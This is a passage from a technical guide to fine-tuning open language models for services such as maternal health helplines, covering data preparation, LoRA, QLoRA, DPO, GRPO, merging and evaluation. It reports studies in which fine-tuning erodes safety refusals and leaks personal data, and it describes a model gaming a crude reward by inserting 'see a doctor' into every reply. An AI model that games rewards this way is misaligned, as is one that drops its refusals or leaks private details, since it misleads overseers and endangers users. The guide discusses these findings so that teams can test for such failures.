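Personal data in the training set may also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Choudhari and Singh's *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes training open chat models of up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. They trained each model on three versions of the pairs, one with personal data removed, one with it left in, and one with it left in and the speakers' roles swapped. They then tested the models on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

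Before fine-tuning, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the harmful requests on average. Afterwards the figure was in single digits, and many of the new answers complied. The damage was worst when personal data had been left in the training data. In those runs, more than a tenth of the responses were both harmful and contained personal details. The models also gave out identifiers when asked philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore the refusals.

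Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal data is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. That seems right, but refusals also declined in models trained on the cleaned messages, so an organisation that has removed every name still has to test for this decline. The study does not establish why personal data made it worse. Messages full of names and booking numbers may teach a model to hand over whatever the other person seems to want.

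*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training can make a model worse at protecting private information even without memorisation. Two OpenAI models trained on customer-support conversations scored 17% and 19% lower on a test of whether they keep information private when the situation calls for it. Training on mathematics problems lowered the score by less than 2%. A support assistant that can see customer records therefore needs to be tested for what it reveals from its prompt, even if its training data contained no personal details.

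### From a raw record to a training example

Once the records are clean, a script can turn each one into a request and a desired answer. The invented example below uses the field names from IDinsight's urgent-message model, which Zhao and Samey designed to return structured data that other software can read.

| | Raw record | Finished training example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | None | Choose the danger sign that best fits the message, or "NOT URGENT". (The list of signs follows.) |
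| Message | "hi its Thandi 082 555 0143 my baby is 3 days and she dont want to feed since last nite" | "hi its Lerato my baby is 3 days and she dont want to feed since last nite" |
| Staff entry, then answer | "Feeding. Phoned back 21:55, sent to clinic" | best_matching_rule: "Feeding problems"; reason: "The newborn has not fed since last night." |
| Date and caller | 14 March 2026, caller 20817 | Stored in a separate file |

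The script doesn't correct spelling because live messages will contain similar misspellings. IDinsight's format also includes a probability, in steps of 0.05. A helpline whose staff recorded only a label should omit the probability rather than invent one.

Software then formats the request and answer with the starting model's chat template, which uses fixed markers to separate a user's message from the answer. Templates differ between models, and the right one normally comes with the model's tokenizer. If training and the live service use different templates, the model will receive every question in a format it was not trained on. The instruction used in training should also match the one used in the live service word for word.

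Training normally computes the loss only on the answer's tokens (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Some training tools include every token by default, so this setting is worth checking.

### Keeping the test separate

A model that has seen a test question during training can score well by remembering the answer. Picking test messages at random does not prevent this. A mother who gets a slow reply may send almost the same question three times, and those messages can end up in both the training data and the test.

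The organisation should remove duplicates first, then divide the remaining data into training and test sets by caller, clinic or publication, keeping everything from one source in the same set. Dividing by date gives a harder test. A helpline could train on messages up to June and test on those from July to September, which may include a new vaccine campaign or new slang. The two methods can give different scores, and the score on later messages is the better guide to how the model will do next month.

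The last check is to compare every test example with the training data. A script can flag any pair that shares, say, eight words in a row. Short messages may be nearly identical without sharing that many, so a person should also read the closest matches. When a pair overlaps, the organisation should delete the training copy, since staff have already put effort into checking the test.

### How many examples are enough

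A narrow task may need only a few hundred examples. *SFT-TA* (2025) trained models to find themes in text. Most of the gain came between 100 and 300 labelled examples, and increasing the number to 900 mainly made results more consistent between runs. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen model to extract what texts share and where they conflict. Training on a quarter of the data gave most of the improvement and made the model competitive with one more than four times its size.

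For general question answering, careful selection can matter more than quantity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites the LIMA result, in which training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples worked as well as training on more than 50,000 noisy ones. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected tenth of a dataset beat models trained on all of it in nearly every test. Much of that dataset was repetitive or poor, so the result is weaker evidence for discarding examples that experts have already checked.

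More good data can still help. When O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of new examples from 5,000 to 15,000, the model's loss on unseen examples, a measure of how little probability it gives the right answers, fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another. Training once on 10,000 different examples also worked better than training twice on 5,000. After about two passes through the data, the loss began to rise. However, their graders did not rate the answers worse after eight passes, so an organisation should look at the answers as well as the loss before deciding when to stop training.

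Adding training examples can make a model worse when the aim is to teach it facts. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. Models trained on 1,920 questions did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. The decline was steepest when the model did not know the answers before this training. A clinic that wants its model to give new vaccine schedules would do better to supply the schedules through retrieval than to train the model on them.

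Nobody has established how many wrong answers a dataset can safely contain. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. The paper's abstract describes dramatic harm from 10 to 25% wrong answers, but its results section describes the effect as insignificant. The results show more clearly that mostly wrong data did serious damage and that the original GPT-4o did better than nearly all the fine-tuned versions.

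An organisation can check whether more data would help by training on a quarter of its data, then half, then all of it, and comparing the results on the same test. If the score is still rising, more labelling is probably worth the money. If it has levelled off, staff time is better spent on correcting labels and finding examples of the mistakes that remain.

### Examples written by a stronger model

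A stronger model can write requests, answers or both cheaply; IDinsight's dataset cost $50. But the model can also pass on its own errors, which may have caused HelpMum's unsafe vaccine advice, and leave out hard cases, as happened with IDinsight's ambiguous messages. Generated text also tends to be tidier and less varied than real messages. The test set should therefore consist of real messages wherever possible, because a generated one would mostly measure how closely the adapted model resembles the generator.

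Another model can help check the data, but its reliability varies with the kind of mistake. De Bourcy and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for errors in a benchmark's labels for personal details. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the decisions they checked on whether annotators had missed a detail, but with only 85% of those they checked on details that annotators had labelled and a filter had not. An expert should therefore check a sample of each kind of decision separately, and read every answer in which a mistake could injure someone.

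The stronger model's terms of use apply to the text it generates. Commercial services often forbid customers to use their output to build competing models. A tool that sorts messages for a clinic is unlikely to count as a competitor, but a general chat model in a new language might. The naming rule in the Llama 3.1 licence also covers distributed models trained on Llama 3.1's output. The organisation should keep a copy of the terms that applied on the day it generated the data, and record which model generated each example so that it can remove those examples later. Sending real messages to a commercial model as samples to imitate may also go beyond what their writers agreed to.

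### Adding general data and refusals

If a dataset covers only the new task, nothing in training preserves the model's other abilities. O'Neill and colleagues saw this in a test of whether models follow explicit instructions, such as a limit on length. Between one and four passes through the data, scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 15 points on average. Mixing in some general requests with good answers trains the model to keep those answers probable too.

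The same reasoning applies to refusals. If the dataset includes harmful requests followed by suitable refusals, training penalizes changes to the weights that make those refusals less likely. These examples are probably most needed for a model that will write open-ended answers, since *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-style data weakened refusals while data for narrow tasks mostly did not.

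Ai2's published training data for Olmo 3 is one source of general examples of refusals. Staff will probably have to write some refusals themselves, in the service's own languages and with the same template and tone as the other answers. For a maternal health line, one example might decline to tell a man what to put in his girlfriend's tea to end her pregnancy without her knowledge. A matching example should answer a woman who asks which teas are unsafe during pregnancy, so that the model does not learn to refuse every question about tea and pregnancy. The safety test should not include any of these requests, because the model could pass by having memorized them.

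## Training methods, from full fine-tuning to small added weights

Once the examples are ready, an organisation has to choose a training method. The main ones need different data and suit different jobs.

| Method | Training data | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Full supervised fine-tuning | Requests with good answers | Large changes, when memory is plentiful |
| LoRA | The same | Most narrow jobs |
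| QLoRA | The same | Narrow jobs on a small graphics card |
| Continued pretraining | Raw text | Adding a language or a field |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | Tone and judgement |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Problems a program can mark | Mathematics, code, strict formats |
| Merging | None | Combining models trained separately |

LoRA and QLoRA only determine which numbers change during training, so an organisation can combine them with most of the other methods.

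### Full supervised fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. For each batch of examples, the training software calculates the loss, which is the negative average log-probability of the tokens in the answers, so lower is better. It then works backwards through the network to find each weight's gradient, which shows how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser uses these gradients to adjust the weights. With 32 examples per batch, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 313 updates.

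The most common optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next change. These averages are a large part of why training a model takes so much more memory than running it. A typical setup stores the weight (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and the two averages (8 bytes). At 16 bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights needs 128 GB, while the largest A100 chip has 80 GB.

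Some setups use less memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the memory needed for full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model at 560 GB or more. That is 8 bytes per weight, enough to store the weight, its gradient and both of the optimizer's running averages at two bytes each.

### How LoRA works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. A weight matrix is a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. If W is the original matrix, the adapted model uses

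$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in its place. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, and α is a fixed number that controls the size of the added part. With α = 32 and r = 16, the software doubles BA before adding it.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 values. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices A and B have 65,536 values each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

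In exchange, LoRA can make only certain kinds of change. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B is (1, 2) and A is (3, 4), the product BA has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Whatever numbers B and A contain, one row will be a multiple of the other. At rank 16, every row of the update is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory.

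Before training, the software fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts training with its original behavior.

After training, the organisation can add the update to W permanently, which leaves the model as fast as before, or keep A and B in a separate file, the LoRA adapter. At rank 16 on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has about 44 million values and takes up 88 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, one server can hold a single copy of the original model and use many LoRA adapters with it at once. A charity could then use the same graphics card to run one adapter that sorts messages and another that drafts replies.

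Most small add-ons trained for open models use LoRA. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (*Efficiency vs. Alignment*, 2025) retrieved the settings files of 49,982 such add-ons from Hugging Face and found that 48,007 used LoRA.

### QLoRA and the memory it saves

LoRA needs gradients and running averages only for the added values, but the computer still has to hold the original weights in memory. QLoRA, introduced in 2023, stores those frozen weights in about four bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and keeps a scale for each block. To compute each layer, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits, then discards the converted copy. A and B stay at higher precision because training has to make small changes to them.

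For a model with eight billion weights, the memory works out as follows.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Added values, gradients, copies and averages | 112 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 4.7 GB |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the software stores to calculate weight updates, which can take up more memory than the model. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used QLoRA on Google's Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights. At four bits, those weights take up 1.3 GB, but training needed about 10 GB, even with one example at a time and with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating activations as needed. Before a long run, an organisation should therefore try a few updates on its longest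 examples, which are the most likely to exhaust the memory.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every case. On small and medium-sized collections of requests and answers, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of updates, but only when it added weights to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, and when the added weights had enough capacity for the data.

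Its figures allow a rough estimate of that capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits of information per weight, and text typically contains about one bit per token that the model could not already predict. A rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B can therefore store about 88 million bits. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens contain at most 5 million bits of new information, which easily fit. Ten billion tokens in a new language contain more than a hundred times what the adapter could store. The estimate is cautious because it assumes the adapter memorises the whole text, and a useful model needs to learn much less.

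Baseten (2025) found a limit of this kind in a model that writes clinical notes. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000. Each answer was about 1,000 tokens long, so the 30,000 answers held about 30 million bits. In a model with eight billion weights, a rank-4 adapter could store about 22 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 44 million, so the estimate would also put the limit between ranks 4 and 8.

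Earlier comparisons often found that full fine-tuning performed better, but some of that advantage may have come from the learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 repeated runs of each version. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was two to three points more accurate. When they searched for the best rate for each method on one of the models, the difference disappeared. But a 2024 study they review found that LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics with Llama 2, and that a rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

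Researchers have also published dozens of variants of LoRA, many with large reported gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) looked at 64 such studies and found that 46 used a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned nine variants and plain LoRA in the same way, the best results were within one or two percentage points of each other. A small team can safely start with plain LoRA and spend its time on tuning the learning rate rather than on comparing variants.

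### The settings that matter

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. If it is too low, the model barely learns in the time available, and if it is too high, training destroys what the model already knew. Lee, Ko and colleagues trained the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on 100,000 mathematics problems at rank 128. Its accuracy on new problems depended on both the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each update.

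| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| 0.00006 | 15.5% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| 0.0006 | 18.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.001 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| 0.002 | 1.5% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| 0.004 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

All three batch sizes reached about 20%, but larger batches needed a higher learning rate. A team that cannot test many combinations should therefore fix the batch size and try several learning rates, each about three times the last.

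Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of fewer than 100 updates. The best rate hardly depended on the rank r, because LoRA multiplies BA by α/r. The effect of a learning rate also depends on α, so copying the rate from one project and α from another may produce a very different run. Thinking Machines Lab used α = 32, which at rank 128 multiplies BA by 0.25, while Lee, Ko and colleagues set α equal to the rank, which multiplies it by 1.

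It is less clear how much batch size itself matters. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, also searched for the best learning rate at each batch size, yet found that batch size could change accuracy by more than 10%. Very large batches may explain much of this, since they leave few updates in a single pass through the data. At 512 examples per batch, 100,000 examples give only 195 updates. Lee and Lee also dispute the common advice that smaller batches are always better. The best batch size grew with the dataset but barely changed with the rank or the size of the model, so a project can search for it with less compute on a smaller model, as long as it uses all of its data.

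In LoRA, the choice of layers to adapt can matter more than the rank. A language model has attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Thinking Machines Lab got worse results from LoRA on the attention layers alone at rank 256 than on the feed-forward layers alone at rank 128, although the number of added values was almost the same. Applying LoRA to every layer at rank 16 is a sensible start for a few thousand training examples.

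One to three passes through the data are usually enough. O'Neill and colleagues saw the loss on unseen examples rise after about two passes. A small dataset of short labels may need more.

What a model is trained to write can also affect its accuracy. When Alderete and colleagues trained a LoRA model to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict, its accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Training it to add a meaningless sentence of the same length brought no improvement. IDinsight's helpdesk format, which puts a short reason after the danger sign, may therefore help with training as well as checking.

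### A complete recipe

Paramkusham trained three instruction-tuned models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018 with 11 GB of memory. The health data contained 9,502 questions and answers from medical exams and research abstracts.

| Setting | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 4 bits (QLoRA) | Fits the model on the card |
| Rank and α | 16 and 32 | Multiplies BA by 2 |
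| Layers | The four attention matrices in each layer | Adds 3.4 to 6.4 million values |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | Rises to this over the first 3% of updates, then gradually falls |
| Passes | 3 | Makes 891 updates on the health data |
| Batch size | 32 | Averages out differences between examples |
| Dropout | 0.05 | Randomly ignores 5% of the inputs to the added matrices, which discourages memorising |
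| Gradient clipping | 0.3 | Stops one strange batch from causing a huge change |
| Longest example | 512 tokens | Limits memory |
| Version kept | Lowest loss on unseen examples | Avoids the overfitted end of a run |

If the graphics card cannot hold 32 examples at once, the software can process a few at a time, add up the gradients, and then update the weights once. Paramkusham did this for Gemma.

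The recipe came from a study of side effects, so it is a good starting point rather than the best possible setup. An organisation should add the feed-forward layers, given what Thinking Machines Lab found. It should also raise the 512-token limit if its documents are longer, because the software cuts off any text beyond the limit. Paramkusham used TRL, a free training library. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the Thinking Machines article, explains how to reproduce that article's results with TRL.

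### Adding a language

Adding a language usually takes three steps: dealing with the tokenizer, continued pretraining on raw text, and instruction tuning.

The usual measure of a tokenizer's efficiency is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured it for 20 African languages using translations of the same sentences. With the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-5, fertility was 1.88 times that of English for the typical African language and 7.4 times for Amharic, which has its own script. Gemma 4 had the best tokenizer of the 11 in the main comparison, but its average fertility for the African languages was still 2.38 times that of English.

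These ratios can exaggerate the extra cost for languages such as Zulu, which often express in one word what English says in several. Comparing the number of tokens in a page and its translation avoids this problem. Doubling the tokens doubles the cost of training, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. *The Token Tax* (2025) suggests in a thought exercise that it quadruples the cost, which is too pessimistic for most projects. Only the attention calculation grows with the square of a text's length, and it is a small part of the work when texts are short.

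A project can extend the tokenizer by repeatedly joining the pairs of tokens that most often occur together in the new language. The machine translation project *Omnilingual MT* (2026) did this for Llama 3 and cut the average sentence from 80.7 tokens to 44.8 across 212 languages. The model was not trained on the new tokens, so each one needs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explores deriving the new embeddings from existing ones while keeping the model frozen. Continued pretraining can then improve the new embeddings. A project with little text may do better to keep the original tokenizer and accept slower answers, because each new token has to appear many times in the training text before the model can use it well.

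In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted open models to 20 African languages through continued pretraining on about 25 billion tokens. They repeated text in languages with less data up to five times so that Swahili and Afrikaans would not dominate. They also included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to limit forgetting. They tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002 and settled on 0.00005, a quarter of the rate in Paramkusham's LoRA recipe.

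Training Gemma 3 12B only on text in the new languages greatly improved its translation, but its score fell from 24.1 to 23.8 on African-language mathematics and from 48.2 to 46.7 on general knowledge. Adding two billion tokens of code and mathematics, plus 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated from English, raised the mathematics score to 30.9 and the general knowledge score to 48.5.

| Starting model | African languages, before | After | English, before | After |
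|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Qwen 3 8B began far behind Gemma and finished slightly ahead, so a model's score in a language before training is a poor guide to its score afterwards. A short trial run on two candidates is better evidence. Starting knowledge still helped when Yu and colleagues compared two Qwen models with four billion weights each. The one with broader language coverage began higher and ended at 57.1, compared with 54.9 for the other.

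The benefit hardly spread to languages outside the training data. On a set of languages that included Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, the four-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 scored 32.3 before training on the 20 other languages and 32.0 afterwards. When Yu and colleagues added these languages to the data, a version of the model scored 48.6. A project for Acholi speakers therefore cannot count on training in Luganda to improve a model's Acholi.

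Yu and colleagues stopped before instruction tuning, and they name the shortage of good instruction data in African languages as an obstacle to using the models. An organisation that wants an assistant would still have to train one of these models on requests and answers, including refusals. It could translate an English collection, but fluent speakers should correct much of it, because the model will learn to write like the translations.

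### Training on preferences

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. A nurse may find it hard to write the ideal reply to a frightened mother but quickly see which of two replies is kinder and clearer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains directly on such choices. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

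Here x is the request, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The first fraction shows how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second shows the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns the difference between the logarithms of the two fractions into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy.

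The two copies are identical at the start, so the difference is zero, σ is 0.5, and the loss is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. If training raises the difference to 20, then β times the difference is 2, σ is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The difference is summed over whole answers, so small changes to hundreds of tokens can add up to 20.

A failed DPO run is easy to recognise because the loss stays near its starting value of 0.693. This happened when Paramkusham ran DPO on 5,000 pairs, and the model scored the right answer higher in only 51.5% of them, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The run made only one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.000005, a fortieth of the rate in the main recipe.

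The reference copy may also have caused problems. With LoRA, the software can switch the adapter off and use the underlying model as the reference, instead of loading a second model. But Paramkusham's adapter already contained the medical, legal or financial training, so switching it off brought back the original model, and the loss penalised the model for what it had just learned. Merging the first adapter into the model before training a new one for DPO avoids this.

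Projects may already have suitable data. When experts compare two answers, as the doctors did for HelpMum, each clear choice can become a training pair. The organisation then needs new test questions.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where a program can tell whether an answer is right but nobody has written out a good way to reach it. The model tries each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the score for attempt i is

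$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where r_i is the mark, G is the number of attempts, std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are correct and the marks are 1 and 0, the correct ones score about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it in the rest. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

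In reinforcement learning, an attempt graded right or wrong provides only about one bit of information, so a very small adapter may be enough. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter, which has about three million values, did as well as full fine-tuning.

High ranks can be risky. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B on hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse with the same model. It chose the best learning rate for each rank and held it constant, whereas Kazakov and Javat used a common protocol with a falling learning rate for every rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the conflicting results to differences of this kind, not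 to a fixed limit on rank. Low ranks worked in both studies, so there is little reason to use a high one here.

The starting model has to succeed some of the time for training to work. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B stayed below 4% with every kind of adapter that Kazakov and Javat tried, perhaps because they so rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

A charity could use reinforcement learning to teach a model to fill in a form, because a program can check that the totals add up. Advice to patients is harder to train this way because no program can score it reliably. If a crude program rewards the words "see a doctor", the model may learn to put them in every reply.

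### Merging models

Merging combines models fine-tuned from the same starting model, and it requires no further training. In the simplest form of merging, the organisation subtracts the starting model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model and adds the differences to the starting model, often after multiplying them by a number such as 0.5. A language team and a medical team could therefore work separately and then combine their results. The TIES method, which Jacaranda used for AfroLlama3, refines this procedure.

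Adding LoRA adapters together requires care because each adapter changes the model by the product BA, not by A and B separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B = 2 and A = 3 in the first adapter, and B = 4 and A = 5 in the second. The two updates are 6 and 20, so adding half of the second to the first should give 16. If the software adds half of the second B to the first B, and does the same with A, it gets 4 × 5.5 = 22. Paramkusham made this mistake in an early version of the study, and correcting it changed the test results substantially. The correct method places the matrices side by side, which turns two rank-16 adapters into one of rank 32 and takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

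Two updates that each work alone can interfere when combined, even if the arithmetic is correct, so a merged model needs the same tests as a newly trained one.

### Overfitting and forgetting in a training run

An organisation can spot most problems early by recording three losses: one on the training examples, one on unseen examples of the same task, and one on general requests with good answers. The invented training run below shows a typical pattern.

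| Passes completed | Training examples | Unseen examples | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.24 | 1.57 |

After the second pass, the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on unseen ones. This is overfitting, so the version from the second pass is probably the best for the task. The loss in the last column rises from the first pass onwards, which is forgetting. A team that recorded only the first two losses would miss it.

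A rising task score can also hide forgetting. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models for five passes on several tasks. Accuracy rose almost throughout and was usually highest in the last version. Llama 3.1 8B went from 72% to 91% on true-or-false questions about a passage. But a version trained on those questions replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, because it had learned to give one-word answers to everything. This would make a chatbot useless, though it would not matter in a program that accepts only labels.

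A model can also forget a behaviour while its answers remain fluent. When asked whether someone could tamper with food to make people sick without changing its taste, the original Llama 3.2 1B declined to answer. After training on a general collection of requests and answers, it began a rambling reply about acid and heat.

Choosing the version with the lowest loss on unseen examples does not prevent forgetting. Paramkusham chose versions this way for every model in the main recipe, but Gemma's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.53 to 0.46 after the medical training. Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly on the same test after legal training, so the effect depends on the model and the data.

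LoRA may reduce forgetting, but forgetting can still occur. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. However, in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways. According to Alderete and colleagues, they also traced some forgetting to new patterns that LoRA adds to the weights, even when both methods score about the same on the task.

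Reading the model's answers reveals problems that the curves don't show. Before training, a team can write about 30 requests unrelated to the task, such as a letter to a landlord, a sum, a summary in each language the service uses, and a few requests the model should decline. The team saves the starting model's answers and compares them with new ones after each pass. If the model starts giving shorter answers, using the format of the training data, or answering requests it should decline, the team can go back to an earlier version, lower the learning rate, or add more general examples and train again.

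## Testing whether the adapted model does its job

A low loss on unseen examples shows that training worked. To find out whether it was also worth doing, the organisation has to compare the fine-tuned model with alternative systems on the same held-out cases.

### Four systems and one set of cases

| System | What it would mean if this system did as well as the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Starting model with the best prompt the team can write | Training added little |
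| Starting model with retrieval | Documents are enough, and staff can update them |
| Current commercial model with the same prompt | Only privacy, cost or control justifies the fine-tuned model |

For a fair comparison, the alternatives to the adapted model need complete instructions. He and colleagues, who trained a small model to ask for clarification, gave all seven prompted models the same full set of task rules. Every system should also answer every test case. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, an early test on part of one dataset seemed to favour the large commercial models, but the small fine-tuned models did better on the full test set.

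How much retrieval helps depends on the model. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieval raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to 48.5 on 250 questions about fusion research, but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to 63.9 on the same questions. A fine-tuned model is also worth testing with worked examples in its prompt. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), closely related examples raised accuracy more than fine-tuning did, and combining the two worked best.

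Because all the systems answer the same cases, the team can concentrate on the cases where two of them disagree. When Buskila compared Gemma 3 with the medically trained MedGemma, only Gemma was right on 144 exam questions and only MedGemma on 231. If the models were equally good, those 375 questions would split roughly in half, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. Adding retrieval to Gemma corrected 156 answers and spoiled 145, a difference that chance could easily explain. A smaller project might find only 40 disagreements, and one system would have to be right on about 34 of them to give evidence as strong as in the MedGemma comparison. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

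### Scoring a sorting task

Suppose a helpline tests its model on 1,000 messages, 50 of them urgent. The model catches 90% of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Routine | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of urgent messages that the model flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, here 45 out of 93, or 48%. Accuracy is 94.7%, slightly worse than the 95% a program would score by flagging nothing.

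The helpline can use the model to decide which messages nurses read first, but not which ones they can leave unread. The false flags gave nurses 48 extra messages to read. Missing five urgent messages could do far more harm, and those five are among the 907 the model did not flag, so staff still need to read all 907 the same day. The helpline could also lower the score at which the model flags a message. If that raised recall to 98% and false flags to 15% of routine messages, nurses would read about 190 messages first instead of 93, and the model would miss one urgent message instead of five.

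Fifty urgent messages are too few to estimate recall reliably. A model that catches 45 of them could have a true recall of anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Adding more urgent messages to the test narrows that range but distorts the measured precision. With 500 urgent and 500 routine messages, the same model would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so its precision would appear to be 95%. The helpline therefore has to calculate precision using the share of its real messages that are urgent.

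With many categories, a good overall score can hide failure on the rare ones. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

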